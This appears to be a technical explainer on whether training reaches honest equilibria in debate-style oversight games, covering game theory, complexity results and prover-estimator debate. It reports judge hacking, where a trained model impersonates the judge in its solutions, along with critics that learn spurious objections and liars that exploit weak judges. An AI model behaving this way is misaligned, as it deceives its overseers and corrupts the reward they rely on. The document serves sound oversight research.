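# Does Training Reach the Honest Equilibria of Oversight Games?

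## Oversight games, equilibria and training: the basics

An oversight game is a way of training AI models when the person or model that grades their work is less capable than they are. Two models, or one model in two roles, interact over a question. A weaker judge reads the exchange, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward on which the models train. The best-known example is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to get correct answers from such models. Theorists have since proved, for several versions of the game and under stated conditions, that honest answers are the best strategy. "Honest" here means only that the answer is correct, whether or not the model believes it.

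Those proofs describe play at the game's equilibria, but they don't establish whether training produces models that play that way.

### Why a weaker judge needs help

Irving and colleagues order tasks by how a human can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge, so the human's approval can serve as a reward. In a third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for the human to find without help. The human may then approve wrong answers, and a model trained on approval will learn to give answers the human approves, even if they are wrong.

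Judge hacking is the usual name for winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was given only the question and the solution. Reward kept climbing while accuracy on held-out problems peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

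Even before training, a judge who hears only one side tends to agree with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared judges who heard only a model defending its own answer with judges who also heard a critic, on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, the critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate at which they rejected right answers roughly unchanged. Reducing wrong endorsements is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because endorsing a wrong answer reinforces it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds reward. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it.

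People also seem to gain from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two AI models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

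Neither of these last two studies trained the debaters, so they measure how good the verdict is before anyone has optimised against it. A good verdict at that stage is necessary for debate training to work, but far from sufficient.

### Debate as a training method

In the original proposal, two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The agents pick out one line of argument, and the judge needs only to assess where it ends, rather than every consideration for and against the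 two places. The proposal rests on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

Later experiments often give the two players different jobs. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic earns reward when the judge rejects it. The debate experiment of Kenton and colleagues has this form, and one round of it goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a mathematics problem and writes a solution.
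2. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample this decision eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25 (before penalties for bad formatting or excess length).
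5. Both rewards update the same model, which plays the two roles under different prompts. The judge's weights never change.

Self-play means training a model against itself or against a copy that trains at the same time. The reward in this set-up does not use reference answers, which the researchers hold back to measure the effects of training.

With a critic in the game, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, a modest gain over the 72.6% reached without one. A model trained directly on the reference answers reached 77.3%. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak through many further steps, while the model without a critic got worse under the same conditions. This stability matters more than the gain, a point the paper also makes. A developer who has no reference answers cannot tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is valuable.

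Irving and colleagues note that a system deployed after debate training can stop once it has stated its answer, since the statements that follow exist to shape the incentives. A developer therefore mostly wants the game to produce an honest proposer. The critic's honesty matters because it affects the quality of the reward.

### A toy game

A small game with made-up numbers illustrates the theory's claims. The proposer gives either a true answer (T) or a false one (F). The critic either critiques genuinely (G) or always objects (S). A genuine critic exposes a real flaw if there is one and concedes if there is none. The table lists the proposer's reward, which is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, followed by the critic's reward, which is 1 minus that probability.

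| | Genuine critique (G) | Always objects (S) |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer (T)** | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| **False answer (F)** | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

With a genuine critic, the judge accepts 90% of true answers and 20% of false ones. If the critic always objects, the judge loses most of the information that distinguishes true answers from false ones, and the acceptance rates become 60% and 50%.

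A **policy** is a model's rule for choosing outputs, determined by its weights. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to every prompt. The toy proposer's policy is a single number, the probability of giving the true answer.

A **best response** is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. Against a critic that gives genuine critiques (G), the proposer earns 0.9 with a true answer (T) and 0.2 with a false one (F). Against a critic that always objects (S), it earns 0.6 with T and 0.5 with F. T is therefore the best response to either critic and to any mixture of the two. The critic's best response depends on the answer. Against F, it earns 0.8 with G and 0.5 with S, so G is the best response. Against T, it earns 0.1 with G and 0.4 with S, so S is the best response.

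A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In this game, T with S is an equilibrium. A proposer that switched to F would drop from 0.6 to 0.5, and a critic that switched to G would drop from 0.4 to 0.1. It is the only equilibrium, because T beats F against every critic and S is strictly better than G against T.

In a **zero-sum game**, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The rewards above sum to 1, but subtracting a half from each makes them sum to zero and doesn't change how any policies compare. Kenton and colleagues note the same about their own rewards. Two-player games of this kind have a *value*, which is the most the first player can guarantee itself and also the least the second can hold it to. Here the value is 0.6, because the proposer gets at least 0.6 by playing T, whatever the critic does, and the critic can keep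 the proposer to at most 0.6 by playing S.

A **Stackelberg equilibrium** is the outcome when one player commits to a policy first and the other plays a best response. If the proposer leads and commits to T, the critic answers with S and the proposer gets 0.6. If it commits to F, the critic answers with G and the proposer gets 0.2. The proposer therefore commits to T. Letting the critic lead gives the same result, since the proposer plays T whatever the critic does, and the critic, expecting this, picks S. The Stackelberg and Nash equilibria agree in this table, but they can differ when the players' rewards do not sum to zero or when the players cannot randomise freely over their policies, so it matters which one a proof uses.

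In this equilibrium the proposer is truthful, but the critic's objections are all spurious and the judge rejects 40% of the correct answers it sees. Something similar happens in real training. In the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even under a prompt that told it to confirm correct solutions. Much of what it learned was legitimate, such as pointing out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. So a misleading critic does not by itself show that the proposer is giving wrong answers, but it does weaken the proposer's incentive to be truthful. Against S, truth is worth only 0.1 more than falsehood,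 and a somewhat worse judge would make falsehood worth more.

### From the table to a trained model

Nothing in the table describes how a model would come to play T. In practice developers use reinforcement learning, usually by a **policy gradient** method. The model samples replies to a batch of prompts, each reply receives a reward, and an update shifts the weights so that well-rewarded replies become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the core of the update as

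$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $a$ to prompt $s$, and $\Psi$ is a score for how good the reply was. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the reply more likely. A positive score moves the weights that way and a negative one moves them back. A common choice for $\Psi$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which a reply beats the model's average.

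A critic that faces a truthful proposer and picks G and S equally often gets an average reward of 0.25. S earns 0.4, an advantage of +0.15, and G earns 0.1, an advantage of −0.15. Each update therefore makes objection a little more likely, and enough updates bring the critic to its best response. A proposer that faces a critic who always objects, and that picks T and F equally often, gets an average reward of 0.55, and the advantage of truth is only +0.05. If the reward is a single accept-or-reject vote, worth 1 or 0, its random variation is about ten times as large as that advantage. Updates still favour truth on average, but the noise can easily hide this in any one batch.

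In the theory, a best response is a maximum over all policies, including ones the model has never come near, but a policy-gradient step uses a handful of sampled replies and moves the weights slightly. If the model never samples a certain kind of honest argument, that kind earns no reward, so no update can favour it. The opponent also changes during training. In the toy game, G earns the critic more reward than S as long as the proposer is truthful less than half the time, and S earns more after that. A critic that trains alongside an improving proposer is therefore pushed first towards genuine critique and later away from it. These pressures still lead to the correct outcome in this table, because T earns the proposer more than F at every stage. For a game between language models, nobody could write down such a table, and there is no such dominant strategy to rely on.

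Irving and colleagues hoped that in all Nash equilibria of debate both agents would try to tell the truth. Separately, they hoped that some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, could find approximate equilibria and that training would be stable around them. In their example of how this could fail, two agents learn to be honest and forget how to defend against dishonesty, so the next fluctuation toward dishonesty wins. Kenton and colleagues got an encouraging result in their experiment, where accuracy rose and then held. But it levelled off below what the same model reached with reference answers, and they say they do not understand why. A plateau in accuracy could be an equilibrium or just a point where learning stalled.

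Anyone who trains a model on an oversight game, or who has to judge a claim that such training worked, therefore needs to know first what the proof guarantees, whether it still holds for players with limited computing power, whether the game has other equilibria that are dishonest or empty, and whether the judge's systematic errors have moved the honest one. For the training itself, the developer has to choose an update rule that does not make the players cycle, the opponents each player will face, a starting model, and a penalty for drifting away from that model. The developer also needs a way to get the model to try honest, winning arguments that it rarely produces. After training, someone must measure how far the result is from equilibrium, work out how much dishonesty that distance allows, and check whether honest play lasts as training continues. Only then is it possible to say how strongly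 the argument supports a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

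## What a proof of an honest equilibrium promises

A theorem about honesty in an oversight game may establish any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Some equilibrium is honest. In at least one equilibrium the proposer answers correctly. There may be others in which it doesn't, and training could end at one of those.
2. Every equilibrium is honest. Once neither player has anything to gain by changing, the proposer's answers are correct.
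3. Every approximate equilibrium is mostly honest. If neither player can gain more than a small slack, α, the proposer answers correctly on all but a small share of questions.

A developer needs the claim about approximate equilibria, because training can't be expected to reach an exact one. In the toy game above, the only exact equilibrium has a proposer that always tells the truth. But suppose the proposer lies half the time and the critic always objects. The proposer earns 0.55 and could earn 0.60 by always telling the truth. The critic earns 0.45 and would earn the same by giving genuine critiques. So neither player can gain more than 0.05 by changing strategy, but half of the answers are false.

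Published work differs in which claim it aims at. Irving and colleagues hoped that all Nash equilibria of debate are honest, but did not prove it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions, and proves this under certain conditions for approximate equilibria of its own protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also relies on approximate equilibria, and treats it as a separate claim that training has reached one. However, it words the honesty requirement more loosely, saying that no dishonest answer would earn more. This allows a dishonest answer to earn exactly as much, in which case honesty is an equilibrium but perhaps not the only one.

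### Debate and PSPACE

The oldest result about debate concerns optimal play. Irving and colleagues let the debaters compute without limit but model the judge as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

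On its own, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one player offers a statement x for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes the check?", which gives the class NP. Sudoku is an example, since a grid is hard to fill in but easy to check. If a critic may then reply with y, the question becomes "is there an x that passes whatever y the critic picks?" Each further turn adds another choice to the question. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

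Their theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves the problem. The proof is short. A textbook result turns every question $q$ in such a problem into a statement

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

that is true exactly when the answer to $q$ is yes. Here $H$ is the judge. The proposer chooses each $x$ that follows "there is" (∃) and the critic chooses each $x$ that follows "for all" (∀). If the statement is true, the proposer always has a choice that keeps it true whatever the critic does next, so the judge accepts at the end. If it is false, the critic always has a choice that keeps it false, and the judge rejects.

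A small example shows how much depends on the word "optimal". The claim is that there is an x such that, for all y, the formula (x or y) and (x or not y) is true, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The proposer defends the claim and picks x, the critic picks y, and the judge checks whether the formula is true.

- If the proposer picks x = 1, both brackets hold whatever y is. The claim is therefore true, and the proposer wins.
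- If the proposer picks x = 0, the formula shrinks to "y and not y", which no y satisfies. The proposer loses to every reply, although its claim is true.

The judge evaluates the final formula correctly in either case, but its verdict matches the truth of the claim only if the players choose well. The critic can also cause a wrong verdict. If the formula is (x or y) and (not x or y), the claim is false, because y = 0 makes the formula false for both values of x. But if the critic plays y = 1, the formula is true and the proposer wins.

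In these examples the proposer has to defend a fixed claim, so it doesn't choose whether to be honest. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version that matters for training, where the proposer first picks the answer it will defend. For each question, the correct answer can survive every possible critic if the proposer argues for it well, and no other answer can. A proposer with unlimited skill can therefore guarantee a win by telling the truth.

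### Cross-examination and NEXP

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits Barnes and Christiano with extending the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP by adding cross-examination. NEXP contains problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. A debater could not write out such a proof and can only describe the part under discussion, which leaves a dishonest debater free to change its story about the rest.

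Cross-examination lets a player question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the recent part of the debate. Suppose a proposer claims that there are six multiples of 3 up to 15, when there are five. It splits the claim into "three between 0 and 9" (3, 6 and 9) and "three between 9 and 15" (9, 12 and 15), so it counts 9 twice. Whichever half the critic attacks, the proposer says that 9 belongs to that half. A copy that doesn't know which half is under attack has to place 9 in one of them, which makes the other half false. Here the critic could ask the proposer where 9 belongs before attacking either half, but in an exponentially long proof it would have to ask about far too many places. Questioning copies instead holds the proposer to one fixed proof without anyone writing it down.

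So cross-examination enlarges the class of questions, but the result is still about optimal play between debaters with unlimited computing power, as Buhl and colleagues note.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that commitment matters in less exotic games too. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier given only those pixels. The honest player argued for the true digit and the liar for a false one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player won on only 74.4%. With four pixels the drop was larger, from 85.2% to 59.7%.

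### All equilibria of a zero-sum game are worth the same

In a zero-sum game, a dishonest equilibrium can't give the proposer a higher payoff than an honest one. If it could, a proof that an honest equilibrium exists would not be very reassuring.

Write $u(a,b)$ for the proposer's expected reward when it plays policy $a$ and the critic plays $b$. The critic's reward is $-u(a,b)$. Suppose $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ are both Nash equilibria. Then

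$$u(a,b) \;\ge\; u(a',b) \;\ge\; u(a',b').$$

The first inequality holds because $a$ is a best response to $b$, so the proposer can't gain by switching to $a'$. The second holds because $b'$ is the critic's best response to $a'$, so the proposer gets at least as much playing $a'$ against $b$ as against $b'$. Running the same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives $u(a',b') \ge u(a,b)$. Both equilibria therefore have the same value, $v$, and the middle term also equals $v$.

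The strategies can also be exchanged, so $(a',b)$ is an equilibrium. No proposer policy earns more than $v$ against $b$, because $a$ is a best response to $b$ and earns $v$. No critic policy holds $a'$ below $v$, because $b'$ is a best response to $a'$ and holds it to $v$.

The proof requires only a zero-sum game and two equilibria, so it also applies when the players are limited to neural networks of a certain size. But a training run that stops because no small change to the weights helps may not have reached such an equilibrium.

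It follows that every proposer policy in an equilibrium *secures* $v$, meaning that it earns at least $v$ against every possible critic. So if every policy that ever lies secures strictly less than $v$, no equilibrium contains a lie. The toy game meets this condition: always telling the truth secures 0.6, while lying on a share q of questions secures at most 0.6 − 0.1q, because the critic can always object. The idealised game of Lechner and colleagues meets it by the widest possible margin, since a correct answer secures a certain win and a wrong one loses to the best critic.

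Many papers state their results as *completeness* and *soundness*, without mentioning equilibria. In the 2023 definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, completeness means that an honest defender of a true claim wins with probability at least c against any opponent, where c is above one half. Soundness means that any defender of a false claim wins with probability at most s against an honest critic, where s is below one half. If the proposer chooses which answer to defend, and the protocol has both properties for either answer, then the winning probability the proposer can guarantee is at least c − s lower when it lies. Such a theorem therefore rules out dishonest equilibria, provided the players can use the honest strategies it relies on.

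The test fails when there are ties. Suppose one number in the toy game is changed so that a critic who always objects confuses the judge completely, and the judge accepts 60% of true answers and 60% of false ones. The proposer then earns 0.6 against this critic whether it lies or not. The critic has no reason to switch to genuine critiques until the proposer lies on more than three questions in seven, so every rate of lying from zero up to three in seven is part of an equilibrium worth 0.6. A developer could not tell these equilibria apart by watching the reward.

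Exchangeability makes this worse. If a lying proposer is part of any equilibrium, it is also in equilibrium with the critic from an honest equilibrium, so switching to that critic would not lower the liar's reward. Ties also arise naturally in debate. Buhl and colleagues point out that in older protocols a dishonest debater can force a draw with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. If the two sides are evenly matched, an honest debater cannot guarantee more than a draw either.

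### What the proofs assume

In the PSPACE theorem, the theorist starts with a problem and chooses a judge to suit it. A developer instead starts with a particular judge, either a person or a model. Optimal play will solve whatever problem that judge's habits of judgement define, which may not be the one the developer had in mind. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and they leave open the empirical question of whether people judge well enough for optimal play to be honest.

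The theorem also requires the judge to answer the last small question correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a protocol in which one player writes out a long computation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that spot. For problems in PSPACE (and a slightly larger class), the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This saves a lot of human effort, but one wrong reading can decide the whole debate.

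The experiment with digits shows what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. The players chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge's responses, not by learning, so the results approximate optimal play. The liar still won on about 11% of images, often by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. On those images, lying was the better strategy against this judge. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules contributed. Players could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest player could not refute an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a lit one.

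Unlimited computing power is the least realistic assumption. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes among all numbers of up to n bits. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic says which. The players keep halving the range until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For 200-bit numbers, this takes about 200 rounds of easy arithmetic for the judge. But the honest proposer has to know the count, and the best algorithm the paper cites would need on the order of 2<sup>100</sup> steps, far more than any existing computer could run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) note that the unbounded model also leaves open whether dishonest players have an advantage once computing power is limited, which proofs for limited players have to address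 directly.

### What the proofs leave open

None of these results includes a learning rule. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should stably converge to optimal play.

Lechner and colleagues criticise later theory for neglecting the learning problem, since a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. In their model, the debaters start without knowing the judge's rule and learn about it only from the verdicts. They construct cases in which debaters who compete cannot learn the correct answers, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge do so after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases show that a game with an honest equilibrium may not be the best procedure for learning honest answers, though they don't show that competition fails on ordinary questions.

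The proofs also don't establish how quickly training would reach the honest equilibrium. Suppose a true claim has only one good opening argument, a particular string of 40 bits. A proposer that guesses at random will find it about once in a trillion debates. Even with a perfect judge and an honest equilibrium, the proposer loses almost every debate in which it defends the truth, so training has almost no honest wins to reinforce.

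An equilibrium may also put few constraints on how the players would behave in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. In the idealised game, a truthful proposer who argues perfectly wins every debate. The critic loses whatever it does, so always conceding is a best response. The proposer can't do better than always winning, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, but this critic would also concede to every lie. If training reached such an equilibrium, the proposer could relapse into dishonesty, as Irving and colleagues feared.

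A Stackelberg equilibrium requires more, since the critic must have a good reply to every policy the proposer might commit to. But training gives the developer only one critic, the one that replies to the final proposer. This matters if the developer keeps using the critic after training. In the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate still runs at deployment, without human feedback, and the user trusts the proposer's answer unless the critic points out a flaw.

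Finally, a guarantee may hold only on average. The PSPACE theorem covers every question, because optimal play must be optimal on each one. The 2026 theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues about approximate equilibria guarantees only that, when its conditions hold, the proposer's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 5ε on a question drawn at random from the training distribution. With ε = 0.01, almost 50,000 answers in a million could be wrong, and they could all concern the same topic. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that is correct in the worst case, not just on average. But if developers train on average reward, a model that plays even this protocol slightly imperfectly could make all of its mistakes on a few kinds of question.

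## Guarantees for players with limited computing power

An honest critic with unlimited computing power can find the flaw in any false argument. A trained model can't always do this, so a dishonest player can build an argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find.

The standard example comes from Beth Barnes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues retell it in their 2026 paper. Let x be the product of two large random primes. A fast test shows both players that x is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A dishonest prover claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of x, into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and the critic has to guess which one to dispute. The critic loses if it disputes a true claim, and if it picks the false one, the prover splits that range into ten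 more. For primes with hundreds of digits, the critic has almost no chance of guessing right every time, so the prover almost always wins even though both players know that x is not prime.

This is usually called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it occurred in practice too, in Barnes's experiments. A proof for players with limited computing power has to show that honesty is the better strategy even against such arguments.

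### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a first solution, which they called *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits the work of both the honest player and the judge. The honest player needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is.

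The simplest protocol has the same form as the one in *Debate is efficient with your time*, where the judge checks a single disputed step of a written-out argument. An honest critic can find any error by going through the steps one at a time. For a computation of T steps, the honest players need time on the order of T log T. The factoring trick fails because the prover would have to write out every trial division, and there are far too many.

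Human judgements vary from person to person, so a second protocol has the prover state how likely a person is to agree with a judgement. In the paper's example, the prover is doing a meta-analysis on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study because its methods are flawed, and states that a person would agree with probability, say, 3/4. If the critic objects, the question goes to human raters. The prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise the critic wins.

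Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if every human probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. Under this assumption, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 when the prover is honest, and accepts a false one with probability at most 2/5 when the critic is honest. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants written into the protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of a single judgement, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the number of judgements scales, but much less so for estimating how many a real experiment would need.

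Complexity theorists have long known how a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover. But the most powerful of those results require an exact mathematical description of the task, so they fail when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. Using two competing players avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines what a single prover can achieve in the same setting.

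Doubly-efficient debate requires the prover to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large change to a piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. If the solution depends on a clever idea, the theorem shows that the honest prover is efficient once it has the idea, but doesn't cover finding it. An AI system might also reach correct conclusions that have no human-checkable argument of manageable length, a case the 2023 paper leaves open.

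### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

The 2026 protocol lets the players examine part of an argument without writing out the rest. The proposer is called the *prover*, and an *estimator* replaces the critic. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and the prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong, so the estimator never has to find the flaw itself.

In the version of July 2026, a debate on a yes-or-no question goes as follows:

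1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A coin weighted with that probability produces a provisional answer, and the prover earns a small reward if its own answer matches.
2. The prover declares the estimator's probability for the current claim too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and a weighted coin settles each one as true or false before the next. A fixed rule combines the results into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
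5. If the prover said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, and play returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
7. In the last round the claim is small enough for a person to judge. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, and human judgement replaces the verdict in step 5.

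The rewards get larger by a fixed factor each round, so the round with human judgement counts most.

In the factoring example, the prover claims that x is prime. The estimator runs the fast test and gives this claim a probability of 0, so the prover does not get the first reward. The prover then presents its ten ranges. One of them must contain a factor, but the estimator cannot determine which, so it gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%, with the outcomes correlated so that exactly one claim is false. The verdict is "not prime", which agrees with the estimator's first answer.

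The prover must then pick a range and name an error. If it says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that the claim is false, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" does no better. If the estimator remains this well calibrated, the prover earns nothing from the whole debate, whereas it would have collected the first reward by answering "not prime".

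### Provable and stable arguments

An honest prover needs an argument that meets two conditions. First, the argument must be *provable* by the class of policies available to the prover, such as all neural networks of a certain architecture and size. An argument is provable if a single policy in the class gives the correct answer to the main question and every subclaim, and supplies the correct evidence at the bottom of the argument. The definition allows failures on a small share of questions.

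A model may be able to prove one argument for an answer but not another. A model that can't factor large numbers can't prove that x is composite by searching ranges for a factor, since it doesn't know which range contains one. But it can carry out each step of the fast primality test, so an argument built from those steps may be provable.

The second condition is *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is within e of the truth, the combined verdict is wrong with probability at most ρe.

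Suppose the claim that a drug works depends on four findings from a trial, all of which must be true, and all of which are. The estimator gives each finding a 5% chance of being false and arranges the coins so that no two come out false together. The verdict is then wrong 20% of the time, four times the error on any one finding, so ρ = 4. If the claim depended instead on a majority vote among seven trials, the verdict would be wrong only when at least four came out wrong together. Errors of 5% on each trial could then make the verdict wrong at most 8.75% of the time, so ρ = 1.75, and the argument is more stable because its evidence is redundant.

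The drug example also shows why the rewards must grow. A dishonest estimator that is wrong by 20 percentage points about the drug can hide this error by misstating each finding by only 5 points. The prover can then challenge only a 5-point error in the next round. If the rewards in that round are four times as large, the estimator loses as much reward for the 5-point error as it would have for the 20-point error.

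In general, the rewards grow by a factor of ρ per round. Number the rounds from d, for the original question, down to 0, where a person judges. Let $e_k$ be the error in the estimator's probability for the claim in round k, and suppose the prover is honest and always picks the subclaim with the largest error. By lying, the estimator can gain at most $e_d/\rho^{d+1}$ from the first reward and $(\rho e_{k-1} - e_k)/\rho^k$ from each later round, and it loses $e_0$ when a person judges. When these are added up, the intermediate terms cancel:

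$$\frac{e_d}{\rho^{d+1}} + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\rho e_{k-1} - e_k}{\rho^k} - e_0 \;=\; \frac{e_d}{\rho^{d+1}} - \frac{e_d}{\rho^{d}}$$

The result is never positive if ρ is at least 1. The estimator therefore can't profit from lying, however it spreads its errors.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem has two parts. They refer to questions drawn at random from the training distribution.

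- **Completeness.** Suppose the argument is provable with probability at least 1 − γ and ρ-stable with probability at least 1 − γ. Then the prover's class contains a policy that, on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, earns an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against every estimator, however large.
- **Soundness.** For every prover policy in the class and every η > 0, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward below $P/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where P is the probability that the prover's answer is correct. This estimator is a circuit that may consult the prover at each gate. Its size is on the order of $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where n is the length of the question.

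Soundness requires neither provability nor stability. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the authors' summary of the first preprint, therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. This is true in the limited sense that a liar can't earn what an honest prover would earn with a good argument. But if no good argument exists, an honest prover may earn no more than a liar, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is honest.

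The paper suggests that a developer can detect this case from the prover's average reward, which would be too low. That works only if the estimator is close to a best response, because a dishonest prover can earn a high reward against a weak estimator.

Theorem 6.2 combines the two parts into a claim about equilibria. It assumes that the argument is provable and ρ-stable, each with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, and that the estimator's class is large enough for soundness to hold with $\eta = \varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. If the slack α is below $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, then in *every* α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 5ε.

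The proof compares two rewards. Let w be the share of questions the prover gets wrong at equilibrium. By soundness, some estimator holds this prover to $(1-w)/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, and the estimator at equilibrium does at most α worse. By completeness, an honest policy would earn at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$, and the prover at equilibrium earns at most α less than that. Therefore

$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}} - \alpha \;\le\; \frac{1-w}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta + \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + (\eta + 2\alpha)\,\rho^{d+1} \;<\; 5\varepsilon.$$

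The conditions on provability and stability are as strict as the one on slack because an honest prover is guaranteed only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on a question where the conditions hold, but could lose about 1 in the last round on a question where they fail. Failures therefore have to be rare enough that these losses don't cancel out the guaranteed reward.

All of these quantities shrink by a factor of ρ with each extra level of debate, so players in a deep debate must play very close to equilibrium. The worst case is a long chain of steps that must all hold. Here ρ equals the number of subclaims per split, and $1/\rho^{d+1}$ is no larger than the chance of catching a single wrong step by checking one step at random. The protocol improves on spot checks only when the argument has some redundancy.

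Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss adding redundancy by backing each human judgement with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But the vote can be wrong if the pieces of evidence share an error, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are independent. If a developer makes arguments stable in this way, safety depends on the assumption that the evidence is independent.

### Building an estimator that nobody can train this way

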